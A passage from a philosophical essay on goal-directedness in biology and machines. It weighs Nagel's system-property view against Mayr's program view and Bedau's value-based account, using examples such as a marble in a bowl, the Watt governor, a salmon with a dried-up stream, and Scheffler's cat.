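Beckner accepted that the regulation of body temperature involves directive correlation, but denied that the excretion of urine does. His view of excretion is compatible with Nagel's example of the blood's water content, because a kidney that produced urine at a fixed rate would excrete it without regulating the water content. To establish goal-directedness here, one has to show that the rate of excretion varies in a way that keeps the water content steady.

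The kidneys are also a problem for the intentional view, which holds that to be goal-directed is to want an end or to be in an inner state analogous to wanting it. Nagel saw its appeal, since an intention exists before the action, so no future cause is needed. But he thought it could not account for the goals of organisms that lack intentions and beliefs, of subsystems within organisms, or of inanimate systems. Woodfield had tried to cover such cases by analogy with wanting, but Nagel thought this stretched the analogy too far.

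### The case against Mayr's program view

The other rival came from biology. In *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis* (1974), Mayr reported that many biologists still thought teleological statements expressed something important that would be lost if they were rewritten without teleological language. He wanted to keep such statements and give them an acceptable basis.

According to Okasha, Mayr holds that a goal-directed process has an endpoint, where it stops, and an evolved program that guides it there. For example, meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, ends in cells with a single set of chromosomes. The program is mainly a set of instructions in DNA, which natural selection has built up over many generations. In a "closed" program the instructions are fixed, while an "open" program can take in information that the animal acquires during its life, which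 allows for learning. Because the program exists before the process begins, nothing in the future has to guide the process.

The requirement of a stopping point fits meiosis better than the regulation of body temperature, which Mayr also counted as goal-directed. A mammal does not stop regulating its temperature when it reaches 37°C. Perhaps each correction has an endpoint, but the program's goal then seems to be the steady temperature rather than the end of any one correction.

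Nagel objected first that people do not consult a program when they judge whether a process is goal-directed. They generally cannot observe one, yet they make such judgements and say what the goal is, so their evidence must come from elsewhere. Suppes agreed in his 1980 *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* that people attribute goals to behaviour without any chance to examine an internal program.

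Okasha finds this objection unconvincing because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Doctors can often recognise measles from the rash, but it is measles because of the virus. In the same way, people might recognise goal-directed processes by watching them, even if what makes them goal-directed is a program that nobody has seen.

The objection is also a problem for Nagel. If a criterion must rely only on what people ordinarily observe, orthogonality is hard to defend, because one usually cannot tell by watching a system whether its variables are independent. For the steam engine, Nagel had to consider what would happen if somebody disconnected the governor, and he had to know which relations are laws of nature. A biologist who asks the same questions about kidneys and muscles needs to know a good deal about the inside of the body. Okasha describes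 Nagel as looking for a purely behavioural definition, but the system-property view isn't purely behavioural, because it appeals to the organisation of parts.

Nagel's second objection was that having a program is not sufficient for goal-directedness, and this objection does not depend on what anyone can observe. His counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches briefly and then contracts, so the leg kicks. The body is programmed to respond this way, but the reflex lacks persistence. If somebody holds the leg down, the reflex does not straighten it in another way.

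This is a better argument, although Mayr had a possible answer. Outside the doctor's office, a sudden stretch of the thigh muscle often means that the knee is giving way, and the contraction helps to straighten it. The reflex may therefore help keep the body upright, which looks like a goal, even if the kick produced by the doctor's hammer has none. But that answer relies on how the reflex helps a larger system maintain a state, not on the mere existence of a program.

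Nagel also criticised Mayr's boundaries. He thought the distinction between open and closed programs was clear enough as an idea but hard to apply. He had similar doubts about Mayr's category of "teleomatic" processes, which reach an end state automatically and do not count as goal-directed. Nagel argued that applying this exclusion consistently would rule out the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to count as goal-directed. The classification of clocks was already disputed, since Rosenblueth and colleagues had denied that a clock's behaviour is purposeful. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr both tested their definitions against examples whose classification they took for granted.

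The two views are consistent, as Suppes pointed out in his review, so one need not choose between them in every case. A genetic program might explain how an animal comes to have kidneys that compensate for changes in the blood, while the compensation is what makes the process goal-directed. If so, the program view describes a common cause of goal-directed organisation in living things, and Nagel's analysis describes the organisation itself. A thermostat can then have that organisation without an evolved program.

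### What changed between 1953 and 1977

Nagel's definition of a goal-directed system was almost the same in 1977 as in 1953: a system whose parts make up for changes that would otherwise take it out of a certain state. In the earlier work he was answering people who thought that biology needed its own logic of explanation, whereas in the lectures he had to deal with rival accounts of goal-directedness, most of them published after his 1961 book. The book had briefly discussed programming. Suppes attributes its larger place in the lectures to the growth of computer science, and he gives the discoveries about DNA as the most important example of the new way of thinking.

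Nagel also came to treat goals and functions more separately, giving a lecture on each. In his 1967 entry, Beckner credits Nagel with translating "a function of the kidney is the excretion of urine" as "the kidney is a necessary condition of urine excretion", and objects that artificial devices can excrete urine too. In Nagel's 1977 formula, the function of an item in a system, during a given period and in a given environment, is to enable the system to do something. Chlorophyll, for instance, enables a green plant to photosynthesize when the plant has water, carbon dioxide and sunlight. Nagel held that functional explanations of this sort are not causal, while explanations of goal-directed processes are.

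It is less clear how new the orthogonality condition was in 1977. Suppes writes in his *Reflections* that Nagel had not discussed the problem of independent variables in 1961. But Bedau cites pages of *The structure of science* (1961) both for the requirement, which Nagel presented there as a routine way to avoid redundant descriptions, and for its use to exclude the simple pendulum. These references make it more likely that Nagel already had the condition in 1961, and in 1977 defended it at greater length and amended it in reply to Woodfield.

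He may also have become more confident that the distinction between goal-directed systems and others is objective. In 1961 he left this open. He pointed out that physicists before Newton had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each was heading for its natural place, and that later physicists had reclassified them. He suggested that the same system might belong in different classes depending on the assumptions used to analyse it. By 1977, according to Okasha, he treated people's judgements about which processes are goal-directed as reliable.

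Nagel is still somewhat cautious in the example of the governor, where he appeals to the absence of any *known* law connecting the arms with the engine's speed. Suppes reads him as accepting that independence is relative to current knowledge. Taken literally, this would mean that a discovery in physics could remove a steam engine's goal without changing the engine. More plausibly, independence depends on what the laws of nature are, and a discovery would only correct a mistake about whether the engine had a goal. That reading relies on the same distinction that Okasha uses to defend Mayr.

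## Why a marble in a bowl seems to pass the test

Nagel appealed to laws of nature because he wanted to exclude some very simple objects. A marble released anywhere on the inside wall of a round-bottomed bowl rolls back and forth until it stops at the bottom. If someone flicks it, it climbs the wall and returns. A pendulum damped by friction does much the same if a gust of wind pushes it aside.

The marble and the thermostat both seem to strive and to be plastic. They also fit the pattern Samengo described, since each ends in one state from many possible starts. The marble can recover only from limited disturbances, since a hard enough flick sends it over the rim, but a thermostat can also fail to keep a room warm if a window is open in January.

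Bedau calls a system that tends toward a steady state an equilibrium system. The steady state can be rest or a regular cycle, such as the endless swing of a frictionless pendulum. The kidneys and muscles that keep the blood at about 90 per cent water also form an equilibrium system, so a criterion for goal-directedness can't exclude all equilibrium systems. The equilibrium problem is to find a condition that excludes the marble and the pendulum but not the system of kidneys and muscles.

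### Why Nagel would not accept the marble

Nagel admitted in 1977 that plasticity and persistence occur in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. Hot coffee cools to room temperature whatever temperature it starts at, and cools again if someone reheats it. If all such processes had goals, Nagel argued, the concept of being goal-directed "would not be differentiating", and would therefore be superfluous.

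The concept would still exclude some things, such as a ball on a flat table, which stays wherever someone pushes it, and a pencil standing on its point, which falls over at the slightest touch. But physicists already distinguish the marble from the pencil by calling the marble's equilibrium stable. "Goal-directed" would mean little more than "stable", which is enough to support Nagel's complaint.

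Bedau adds that the broad usage would attribute the wrong goals to faulty systems. Suppose the contact in a thermostat set to 20°C welds shut. The heater now runs all the time, and the room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, perhaps at 31°C. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the room cools and then returns to 31°C. If plasticity and persistence were enough for having a goal, the broken system would have the goal of keeping the room at 31°C, but most people would say that it is failing to keep the room at 20°C.

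One way to exclude the marble is to make goals depend on human interests, so that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if somebody cares about the state it maintains. Bedau rejects this because it implies that nothing had a goal before there were people, and that undiscovered organisms have no goals because nobody takes an interest in them. He also objects that however much a person cared whether a marble returned to the bottom of its bowl, this would not give the marble a goal.

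All these arguments work only if people's verdicts about particular cases are reliable. Tugby doubts that counterexamples based on intuitions about a concept can support firm conclusions, and he mentions that one could accept the marble as goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile. Okasha points out that "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology. Nagel, however, trusted the verdicts, and so does Bedau, who looks for a condition that fits them.

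### Bedau's search for a missing condition

Nagel's remedy was orthogonality, the requirement that the variables of a goal-directed system be independent of one another. Bedau complains that Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau therefore tries several versions of the requirement, along with other conditions a defender of Nagel might propose. A successful condition would have a "yes" in the second column of this table and nothing in the third.

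| Condition | Do the kidneys and muscles meet it? | Systems without goals that also meet it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Yes | Rubber pendulum, balloon pendulum |
| At least two independent restoring forces govern it | Yes | Magnetic pendulum |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | No | Certain complex equilibrium systems |
| The deflecting forces are independent of the restoring forces | No | None of the pendulums |
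| They are independent apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | Yes | Marble in a bowl |
| The causal link between deflecting and restoring forces is not simple and direct | Yes | Very elaborate pendulums |

Bedau accepts that a simple pendulum does not have two independent variables, but even this may concede too much to Nagel. A bob ten degrees from the vertical can be moving quickly or slowly, in either direction, so its position and speed at a given moment are independent in Nagel's sense. If position and speed count as variables, orthogonality does not exclude the simple pendulum.

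If they do not count, a small change to the pendulum brings in a second variable. Bedau hangs the bob from a rubber band, which changes length with the local temperature. The time a pendulum takes to swing across and back depends on its length *L* and the strength of gravity *g*:

*T ≈ 2π√(L/g)*

The pendulum's period is 2.01 seconds at a length of 1 metre and 2.03 seconds at 1.02 metres. Nobody can work out the temperature from the strength of gravity, so two independent variables now govern the pendulum. Bedau's other version hangs from a balloon, and the pull of gravity on the bob weakens as the balloon rises, though only by about 0.3 per cent over 10 kilometres. Air pressure, which is independent of gravity, controls the balloon's height and so also affects the pendulum. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Friction, draughts and wear affect nearly every real pendulum, so the condition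 excludes only idealised ones.

In both pendulums, gravity is the only force that brings the bob back. The kidneys and the muscles, by contrast, each help to restore the water content of the blood, which suggests that the test should require at least two independent restoring forces. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and the magnet both pull the bob toward its lowest point, but adding a magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal any more than adding a balloon does.

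It is hard to blame the trouble on a lack of coordination between gravity and the magnet, because the kidneys and the muscles don't seem to have any kind of coordination that these two forces lack. According to Bedau, the organs don't work together, since each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood. The kidneys do more if the muscles stop responding, which a defender might call a kind of cooperation, but gravity makes up for a missing magnet in the same way. Without the magnet, the same push sends the pendulum's bob further out, where gravity pulls it back more strongly.

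Bedau then considers requiring that the forces that deflect a system and the forces that restore it be independent. This requirement excludes all the pendulums. For example, if a steady sideways wind pushes on the bob with a force equal to a tenth of the bob's weight, the bob hangs nearly six degrees from the vertical, where the restoring force balances the wind. But the requirement also excludes the kidneys because, as Woodfield argued against Nagel, a goal-directed system that is working properly also matches its response to the disturbance.

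### The Watt governor and the shattered bowl

Nagel's revision allows any balance that the system itself brings about. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, the spread of the governor's arms depends on the engine's speed only because somebody has connected the two.

Laws of nature are still at work inside the machine. Suppose the governor's arms are each 30 centimetres long and swing from a pivot on a rotating spindle. If the arms themselves weigh almost nothing and friction is negligible, the angle *θ* between each arm and the spindle at a steady rate of rotation *ω* is given by:

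*cos θ = g / (Lω²)*

At 60 turns a minute the arms stand about 34 degrees out from the spindle, and at 65 turns a minute about 45 degrees. So the laws of mechanics tie the spread of the arms to the speed of the spindle. But those laws don't require the spindle to turn with the engine. A belt or a set of gears connects the two, and if the belt slips off, the engine can race while the arms hang down. Nagel's claim is therefore true of the arms and the engine's speed, but not of the arms and the spindle's speed.

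The revised condition was supposed to exclude the marble because, as Tugby explains, the laws of motion fix both the forces that displace the ball and the forces that restore it. But they do so only for a given bowl. Near the bottom of a bowl whose curve has radius *R*, the force that pushes a marble of mass *m* back is approximately:

*F = −mgx / R*

Here *x* is the marble's distance from the lowest point, and the minus sign means the force opposes the displacement. If *R* is 20 centimetres, the force on a 5-gram marble is about 0.005 newtons when it is 2 centimetres out, and about twice that at 4 centimetres. No law of nature sets the value of *R*. On a flat plate there is no restoring force, and on an upturned bowl the force pushes the marble further from the top.

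Bedau makes this point by imagining the bowl shattered or its sides sliced off. Nothing then brings the marble back after a push, just as nothing slows the engine once the governor is disconnected. In both cases the balance of forces depended partly on how the system was put together. If that is enough for the governor to meet the revised condition, the marble meets it too.

Bedau is right about the condition on its own. But it was only one part of Nagel's analysis, and the marble still seems to fail another, which requires *other* parts of the system to compensate for a change in one, as the governor's valve does when the engine speeds up. When the marble moves 4 centimetres from the centre, it comes back while the bowl keeps its shape. In the earlier three-part illustration, it is as if *a* jumped from 3 to 6 and then slid back to 3 while *b* and *c* did nothing. Disconnecting the governor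 also leaves two working parts whose states can still vary, whereas shattering the bowl leaves a marble and no second part whose state could vary in response to it.

Tugby reports that Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, draws a related contrast between an ordinary ball, which is the same all the way through, and typical goal-directed systems, which have distinct parts that each contribute something different.

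Requiring a separate compensating part disposes of the marble, but not of a weight on a spring. Pull the weight down 2 centimetres and the spring stretches by 2 centimetres and pulls it back. The spring is a separate part, and its state changes in response to the weight's position. Unhook it, and the weight can be anywhere while the spring has any length, so the connection between them comes from how somebody assembled them. The weight also returns from any distance within the spring's range. It therefore satisfies plasticity, persistence, the revised independence condition and the requirement of a separate part, yet it seems no more goal-directed than the marble. (Strictly, the bowl may count as a compensating part too, since even a glass bowl bends very slightly as it pushes back on the marble.)

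### Complexity and control

The last condition Bedau considers, which comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between what deflects a system and what restores it must not be simple and direct. A slope acts directly on a marble, whereas a rise in the blood's water content causes the kidneys to remove more water only through many intermediate steps.

In reply, Bedau imagines an absurd pendulum. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. The whole device hangs from the bob of a second pendulum, inside a sealed chamber without gravity. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band. The causes of the bob's motion are very indirect, but no matter how many more were added, the pendulum would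 not have a goal.

This succeeds against the idea that complexity makes a system goal-directed, but it is less clear that it succeeds against Van Gulick's condition. The traffic affects the bob, but the bob's position has no effect on the traffic, the waterfall or the current in the magnet. When the bob is out of place, the magnet still pulls it back directly. To make that connection indirect, one would have to add something like a sensor that detects where the bob is and adjusts the current. But the pendulum would then be a device for keeping a bob in position, and many people would say that such a device has a goal.

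The marble and the governor also differ in where the energy for the correction comes from. A flick supplies the energy that returns the marble, just as pulling a weight on a spring supplies the energy that brings it back. The governor's arms only move a valve, and steam drives the engine. This recalls Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between active and passive behaviour. An energy supply is not enough, since the absurd pendulum has one in its waterfall. The error must also control how the system uses the supply.

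Tugby describes negative feedback as another way to exclude balls and pendulums. He thinks it complements Nagel's condition, because it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent under the laws of nature. On this view, feedback is a mechanism that gives a system the independence Nagel wanted.

One has to define feedback by its mechanism, because the same equation can describe a system with feedback and one without it. A mug of coffee at temperature *T* in a room at 20°C cools at a rate roughly proportional to *T* − 20. An ideal heating and cooling unit set to 20°C could change the temperature of a small chamber at a rate proportional to the chamber's difference from 20°C. The two temperatures would follow the same curve, but only the unit measures the difference and uses it to control a supply of power.

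One drawback of defining goal-directedness by feedback is that, if continuous feedback were strictly required, the strike of Rosenblueth and colleagues' frog would not count as goal-directed. Bedau also asserts, in a note, that theories based on internal mechanisms such as feedback face problems analogous to those of behavioural theories. His pendulum examples do not establish this, because none of the pendulums has a sensor.

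### Bedau's own diagnosis

Bedau thinks all these proposals rely on the wrong kind of property. In his view, an equilibrium system lacks a goal when the steady state it maintains is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble can roll about in a bowl without benefiting anyone.

He tests the diagnosis by making the marble's behavior beneficial without changing how it moves. First, he imagines an animal with an organ like a marble in a bowl. The animal keeps its balance if the marble-like object stays at the bottom, and a good sense of balance benefits the animal. (Shrimps have a similar organ, in which a small grain rests on sensory hairs.) Then he imagines people who put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. He argues that the organ and the instrument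 clearly have functions, and that each is at least part of a goal-directed system. Since the marble moves as it did before, he concludes that the benefit makes the difference.

Bedau has added more than a benefit, however. The animal presumably shifts its weight when the marble moves, and the people can shim the table or look for a steadier one. In each case, a larger system now detects an error and corrects it. Bedau anticipates this reply and notes that a marble in a bowl could also be part of a complicated solar system in which nothing has a goal. This shows that belonging to a complex system is not enough, but it leaves open whether belonging to a system that detects and corrects errors is enough, because his solar system does neither.

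A case with a benefit but no such correction would separate the two explanations. Suppose a round stone rolls to the bottom of a hollow in a rock and happens to plug a crack, so that rainwater collects there and tadpoles survive in it. If a flood shifts the stone, it rolls back. The stone's position is good for the tadpoles, but the stone still doesn't seem to have the goal of plugging the crack. This is consistent with Bedau's view that value is necessary for a goal but not sufficient. But it weakens his argument from the organ and the instrument, because adding a benefit to an equilibrium system has not given it a goal.

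The opposite case, with feedback but no beneficiary, tests whether value is necessary. About two billion years ago, natural nuclear reactors operated in uranium deposits in what is now Gabon. Groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction, which heated the water and drove it off. The reaction then died down until water returned. This feedback kept each reactor's power within limits, apparently without benefiting anything. Anyone who finds it natural to say that such a reactor had a goal should reject Bedau's diagnosis, while finding it absurd gives some reason to accept the diagnosis. But intuitions are much less steady about these reactors than about woodpeckers.

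### What it is for an end to be good

Bedau's diagnosis depends on what he means by a benefit. For *X* to be good for *Y*, he says, *Y* must have interests that don't depend on how anyone else values *Y*, and *X* must promote or partly constitute those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably takes no interest in anything. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

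Bedau considers the objection that value is only something observers project onto nature, a position he quotes from the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott. On his theory, goals would then be projections too. Bedau replies that the theory only links goals to value and is compatible with different accounts of what value is, so goals can be objective if value is. He adds that whether a plant is healthy is less controversial than whether an act is just, and that one can investigate a plant's health empirically.

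The first part of this reply is hard to reconcile with his case against making goals depend on human interests. He objected there, among other things, that goals would then not exist without people. A projective theory of value would have much the same consequence for his own account, since without observers nobody would project value onto the woodpecker's meal. To keep the objection, he needs woodpeckers and plants to have real interests whether or not anyone is there to judge them.

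Another objection is that the account might be circular. Bedau explains a thing's end by what is good for it, but many philosophers since Aristotle have explained what is good for a thing by its natural end. He answers that nobody has to combine the two theories, and that even if someone did, each could still be informative, because concepts often depend on one another.

### Ends that harm the one who pursues them

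A reed warbler raising a cuckoo chick catches insects wherever it can find them and brings them back to the nest, going round any obstacles. This behaviour looks clearly goal-directed, but it is bad for the warbler, whose own eggs the cuckoo has pushed out of the nest. Bedau can allow for this because he requires only that the behaviour be of value to something, and it benefits the cuckoo.

But if the end can be good for anyone or anything, the condition excludes very little. Whenever the marble comes to rest, a mite might benefit by sheltering under it. Bedau says value must play an appropriate role, but he doesn't say in this paper what makes a role appropriate. If he required the end to be good for whoever pursues it, he would exclude both the marble that shelters a mite and the warbler's feeding trips.

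In a note, he loosens the condition in another way, saying that the behaviour need not be of value, since it can be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. This helps with a smoker who finds the corner shop shut and walks on to a petrol station for cigarettes. The cigarettes harm him, but he expects them to bring relief. It helps less with the warbler, which presumably has no beliefs about whether feeding the chick is worthwhile.

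One could say instead that feeding whatever gapes in the nest is *usually* good for warblers, because the gaping chick is usually their own. That is plausible, but the value then lies in other occasions when birds behaved the same way, rather than in the behaviour in question. It also comes close to explaining a behaviour's goal by its evolved function, which would blur the distinction between the two.

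Weapons are a harder case, because there may be no suitable beneficiary and no suitable intention. Tugby takes an example from a 1950 paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener, a weapon that homes in on people its designer never meant to harm. Suppose it follows a man who runs left, then right, then behind a wall. Nobody benefits from this pursuit, and nobody intended it. Bedau could reply that the weapon is malfunctioning and that its real goal is the one its designer thought valuable. That reply is sensible, as it is for the thermostat with the welded contact. But the weapon adjusts its course each time the man turns, so it still seems to be directed at him.

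It may be more natural to say that the weapon succeeds at something terrible. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, writes mainly about function but develops an idea that fits this description better than Bedau's does. He observes that we can describe any process with a fixed endpoint as if its earlier stages were for the sake of that endpoint, but nobody takes all such descriptions literally. In his view, a literal description implies a norm, a standard by which the process can succeed or fail. For example, when a student raises her hand to get the teacher's attention, that is what the gesture is for, even if the teacher never looks up.

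Meeting a standard of this kind need not benefit anybody, so the standard can apply to the weapon. It also gives a reason to exclude the marble. If a lump of chewing gum stops the marble halfway down the bowl, the marble hasn't violated any such standard.

It is hard to say where such standards come from when no one has set them. Bauer quotes William James, who argued that survival is a standard supplied by an onlooker, not one that exists in the physical world, and that an animal's organs are as indifferent to its survival as to its destruction. Bauer hopes to answer James by finding norms in nature that depend on no one's mind. James's point applies equally to Bedau's plant. Water keeps both the plant and the whirlpool going, and if survival is good only in the eyes of an onlooker, the plant has no more interest in its water than the whirlpool has. Bedau concedes that explaining the difference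 would take a theory of value, and for now he relies on most people accepting that there is one.

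## Goals that are missing, multiple or abandoned

The marble seems to satisfy the criteria without having a goal. Conversely, a system can have a goal that it never reaches, or one that an observer cannot tell apart from several others. Tugby traces the problem of unreached goals to the philosopher Richard Taylor, who raised it in 1950. Israel Scheffler developed it in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and again in a 1963 book, which contains his examples of a dog trapped in a cave and a cat at a mousehole.

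### Missing goals

A salmon swims upriver toward the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up. Okasha gives this as a case of a goal-directed process whose goal object does not exist. It seems to contradict any behavioural criterion:

1. A system has the goal *G* only if it reaches *G* from various starting points or by various routes.
2. This salmon cannot reach its natal stream from anywhere, because the stream is gone.
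3. The salmon still has the goal of reaching it.

These statements can't all be true. The philosopher Lowell Nissen thought Braithwaite and others were committed to the first, and according to Tugby, he called their theories "trial and success" theories. On these theories, an observer watches systems of some kind reach an outcome in various ways and then attributes that outcome to them as a goal, so behaviour that never succeeds can't count as goal-directed.

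The first statement is stronger than the criterion requires. Braithwaite's variancy, the set of conditions under which a system's behaviour ends in the goal, does not have to include the conditions that actually hold. Suppose that the food in the square of paths may be present or absent. There are now 32 sets of conditions, and the animal that turns back from dead ends reaches food in seven of them. Taking the food away today changes which conditions the animal faces, but the variancy still has seven members. Similarly, the salmon would reach its stream under many conditions in which the stream held water.

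Woodfield suggested in 1976 that theories like Braithwaite's could be repaired in a similar way, by saying that the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles and nothing essential had been missing. Tugby objects that nobody could list everything that might stop a salmon. If an obstacle is anything that stops it, the repair means only that the salmon would arrive unless something stopped it, which is trivially true. This is a fair objection to Woodfield's wording, but one can state a variancy without the word "obstacle". The list for the square specifies which paths are open and whether there is food, and the animal might have succeeded in four of the 32 cases instead of seven, so the result is not trivially true. The result still depends on the list, however.

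Definitions based on feedback have more trouble with the salmon. According to Tugby, Nissen and Garson both argue that a negative feedback system corrects itself using input from its target, so it can't do this if the target does not exist. The argument works against Rosenblueth and colleagues, who required signals from the goal, but not against feedback definitions in general. If a thermostat is set to 20°C and the heater is too weak to warm the room above 14°C, the thermostat's strip still responds to the room's present temperature and keeps the heater on. The difficulty therefore applies more to goals that are objects, such as a stream or a mouse, than to goals that are conditions.

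Sometimes the target exists but the system could not settle on it under any conditions. Suppose a machine overshoots a light by 10 centimetres to the left, then 12 to the right, then 14.4 to the left. Its variancy for stopping at the light is empty. Yet if someone moves the light half a metre, the swings shift with it, because the light's position controls the direction of each correction, though each one is too large. A criterion can count this machine as goal-directed if it requires behaviour to depend on where the goal is, without requiring the system to be able to attain it.

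### Goals that could never exist

These replies assume that the goal could exist. For centuries, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. The variancy for finding one is therefore empty, as is the variancy for doubling the volume of a cube with the same tools, which is also impossible. Yet a geometer could have worked on one problem and ignored the other.

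Asking what she would have done if there had been a method does not help. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, any conditional with an impossible antecedent is true, so "if there had been a method, she would have found it" is also true of someone who was asleep.

The geometer wants a construction that works, not just a drawing that passes her own checks, which she could produce. If someone pointed out a mistake in a drawing that had passed, she would go back to work.

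A simple machine can raise the same problem. Nothing can be colder than −273.15°C, so a cooling unit would run without stopping in any room whether it was set to −280°C or −300°C. No one could tell from its cooling which temperature was its goal. One can reasonably say that the unit has neither goal and simply cools whatever it can, but it is much less plausible that the geometer had no particular goal.

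An artefact can have an impossible function. Bauer mentions the launching apparatus that Samuel Langley built to give his flying machine, the Aerodrome, its initial lift. According to Bauer, the laws of physics made this impossible. Langley's intention determines the apparatus's end, but a behavioural criterion cannot appeal to intentions.

### Multiple goals

In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. Its crouching is compatible with waiting for a mouse, but also with waiting for a bird. Scheffler pointed out that we can't tell which it is waiting for from what it would chase. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream within reach, although it is not crouching there to get cream.

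Tugby compares this with a problem about dispositions, which are properties such as fragility that concern what a thing would do. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a polystyrene dish is not fragile, but striking it makes a noise that annoys a man nearby so much that he rips it apart. The dish would break if somebody struck it, but only because the noise would annoy the man. Similarly, the cat would pursue cream because it likes cream, but that liking has nothing to do with why it is crouching.

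This suggests looking at what the crouching depends on. If the mice moved to a hole across the room and the cat could smell them there, it would crouch at that hole, but it would stay where it was if someone moved a bowl of cream from the kitchen to the porch. Fulda's cheetah, which would have turned left if the gazelle had, passes a similar test. By this test, the cat's goal is mice rather than cream, but the test may not distinguish mice from voles. If the cat would follow either in the same way, its goal is perhaps just small prey.

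Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby might want milk, play or a cuddle, and Tugby thinks there should be a definite fact about which. One can ask what would have stopped the crying. If milk would have stopped it and a cuddle would not, milk is the better answer. If either would have stopped it, it isn't obvious that only one of them was the goal.

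### Accompaniments and effects

The problem is worse when one result always accompanies another. Suppose that whenever a system reaches *G*, the condition *E* also holds. Then every set of circumstances that leads to *G* also leads to *E*:

*V(s, G) ⊆ V(s, E)*

The accompaniment therefore has a variancy at least as large as the goal's. The animal in the square reaches the food in seven of the original sixteen conditions, but it ends up at one corner or another in all sixteen. If plasticity alone identified goals, being at a corner would be a better candidate than reaching the food. The striving criterion excludes being at a corner, since an animal that wandered at random would also end up at one. The criterion does not exclude a patch of shade that always lies over the food, because the animal heads for both far more often than chance would predict.

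An experimenter can move the shade. Wright's plankton, which follow an artificial light, are a similar case. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* describes another, from Sommerhoff, in which a rat has learned its way through a maze to a box of food. It reports that if someone floods the maze and puts the rat in at the entrance, the rat swims to the box, so it was evidently not just repeating a series of running movements. Because the flood leaves the food in the box and the box in its place, further experiments would be needed to show which of these the rat is seeking.

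Some accompaniments of a goal cannot be separated from it. Blood that is 90 per cent water is also 10 per cent other substances, so no experiment could hold one figure steady while changing the other. This is not a problem, because both figures describe the same state.

Effects further along a causal chain make the goal harder to identify. A woodpecker that swallows a grub also fills its stomach and later gains energy. Okasha suspects that picking out "the" goal in such a chain is partly a matter of convention, as he thinks it is for functions. Breaking the chain can rule out some candidates. In Ivan Pavlov's sham-feeding experiments, food that a dog swallowed fell out through an opening in its gullet, and the dog went on eating for much longer than usual. The end of a meal must therefore depend on something that happens after swallowing, though several later effects remain candidates for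 the goal.

Experiments that separate two results can also point to a goal that few people would have named. If a lamp keeps a thermostat's strip slightly above 20°C, the heater stays off while the room cools to 12°C. Strictly, the device responds to the temperature of its strip. A cat may likewise pounce on a toy mouse, which suggests that its goal is a small moving object. But if the cat bites the toy, finds that it is cloth and returns to the hole, its behaviour depends on more than movement, whereas the thermostat has no second source of information. Perhaps the thermostat's goal is to regulate the strip's temperature and its function is to regulate the room's. The room's temperature is the goal only in ordinary conditions, when the two temperatures agree.

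### Abandoned goals

People are the clearest examples of beings with goals, but they often persist less than a thermostat does. Okasha observes that some people pursue a goal briefly and then do something else. When an attempt fails, they may change their goal or give up instead of trying another method. He infers that theorists count human action as goal-directed because it comes from a conscious representation of a goal, not because it resembles the regulation of body temperature.

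Tugby takes two examples from Nissen that are a problem even for a criterion based on what a system would do. One person wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Another wants to lift a heavy weight but would immediately pull a muscle. Scheffler's dog, which paws at the door of its cave to get out, can illustrate the same point. In Tugby's version, the dog has the goal of leaving, but there is a deep freeze outside, and if the door opened the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay.

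Adding "provided that its goal did not change" would make the definition circular. Lewis proposed a solution to the corresponding problem for dispositions. In C. B. Martin's example, a wire is live, but a device would cut the power the moment a conductor touched it. Lewis would consider what would happen if the wire kept the physical property that makes it live. Similarly, one could consider what the dog would do if the relevant state of its brain stayed the same after the door opened. This isn't circular if one can identify that state without mentioning goals, but the criterion would no longer be purely behavioural. It would also fail to cover the weightlifter, whose goal stays the same while his muscle gives out.

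David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offer a more promising repair. They hold that a thing has a disposition if it would show the relevant behaviour in a suitable proportion of cases. Tugby mentions their account as one of the better recent proposals, though he notes that it too faces a charge of triviality. The account suits striving and plasticity because both come in degrees. If the dog would leave in 90 out of 100 kinds of weather and stay in during the ten coldest, it has a strong tendency to leave, and it keeps that tendency during tonight's freeze.

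Giving up can be evidence of a goal. Barandiaran and Rama count "coherent abandonment" as one way goal-directed behaviour may end. For instance, a cat that leaves a mousehole sooner when the scent is old is adjusting its wait to its chance of catching a mouse. If it left at random times, an observer would have less reason to think it was waiting for one.

Neither reply covers someone who would give up at any obstacle. Suppose a man decides to phone his sister but would drop the idea if he had to dial twice. His behaviour has almost no plasticity, so by the criteria it is barely goal-directed. That is a reasonable description of how he pursues the goal, but he has the goal of speaking to her as definitely as a more determined brother would. Another man might resolve to learn Greek and forget an hour later, before he opens a book. He had a goal, but there was no behaviour to measure. A defender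 can answer that the criteria are for goal-directed *behaviour*, which he never produced, but would then be conceding that they don't cover every case of having a goal.

### Holding the wrong state

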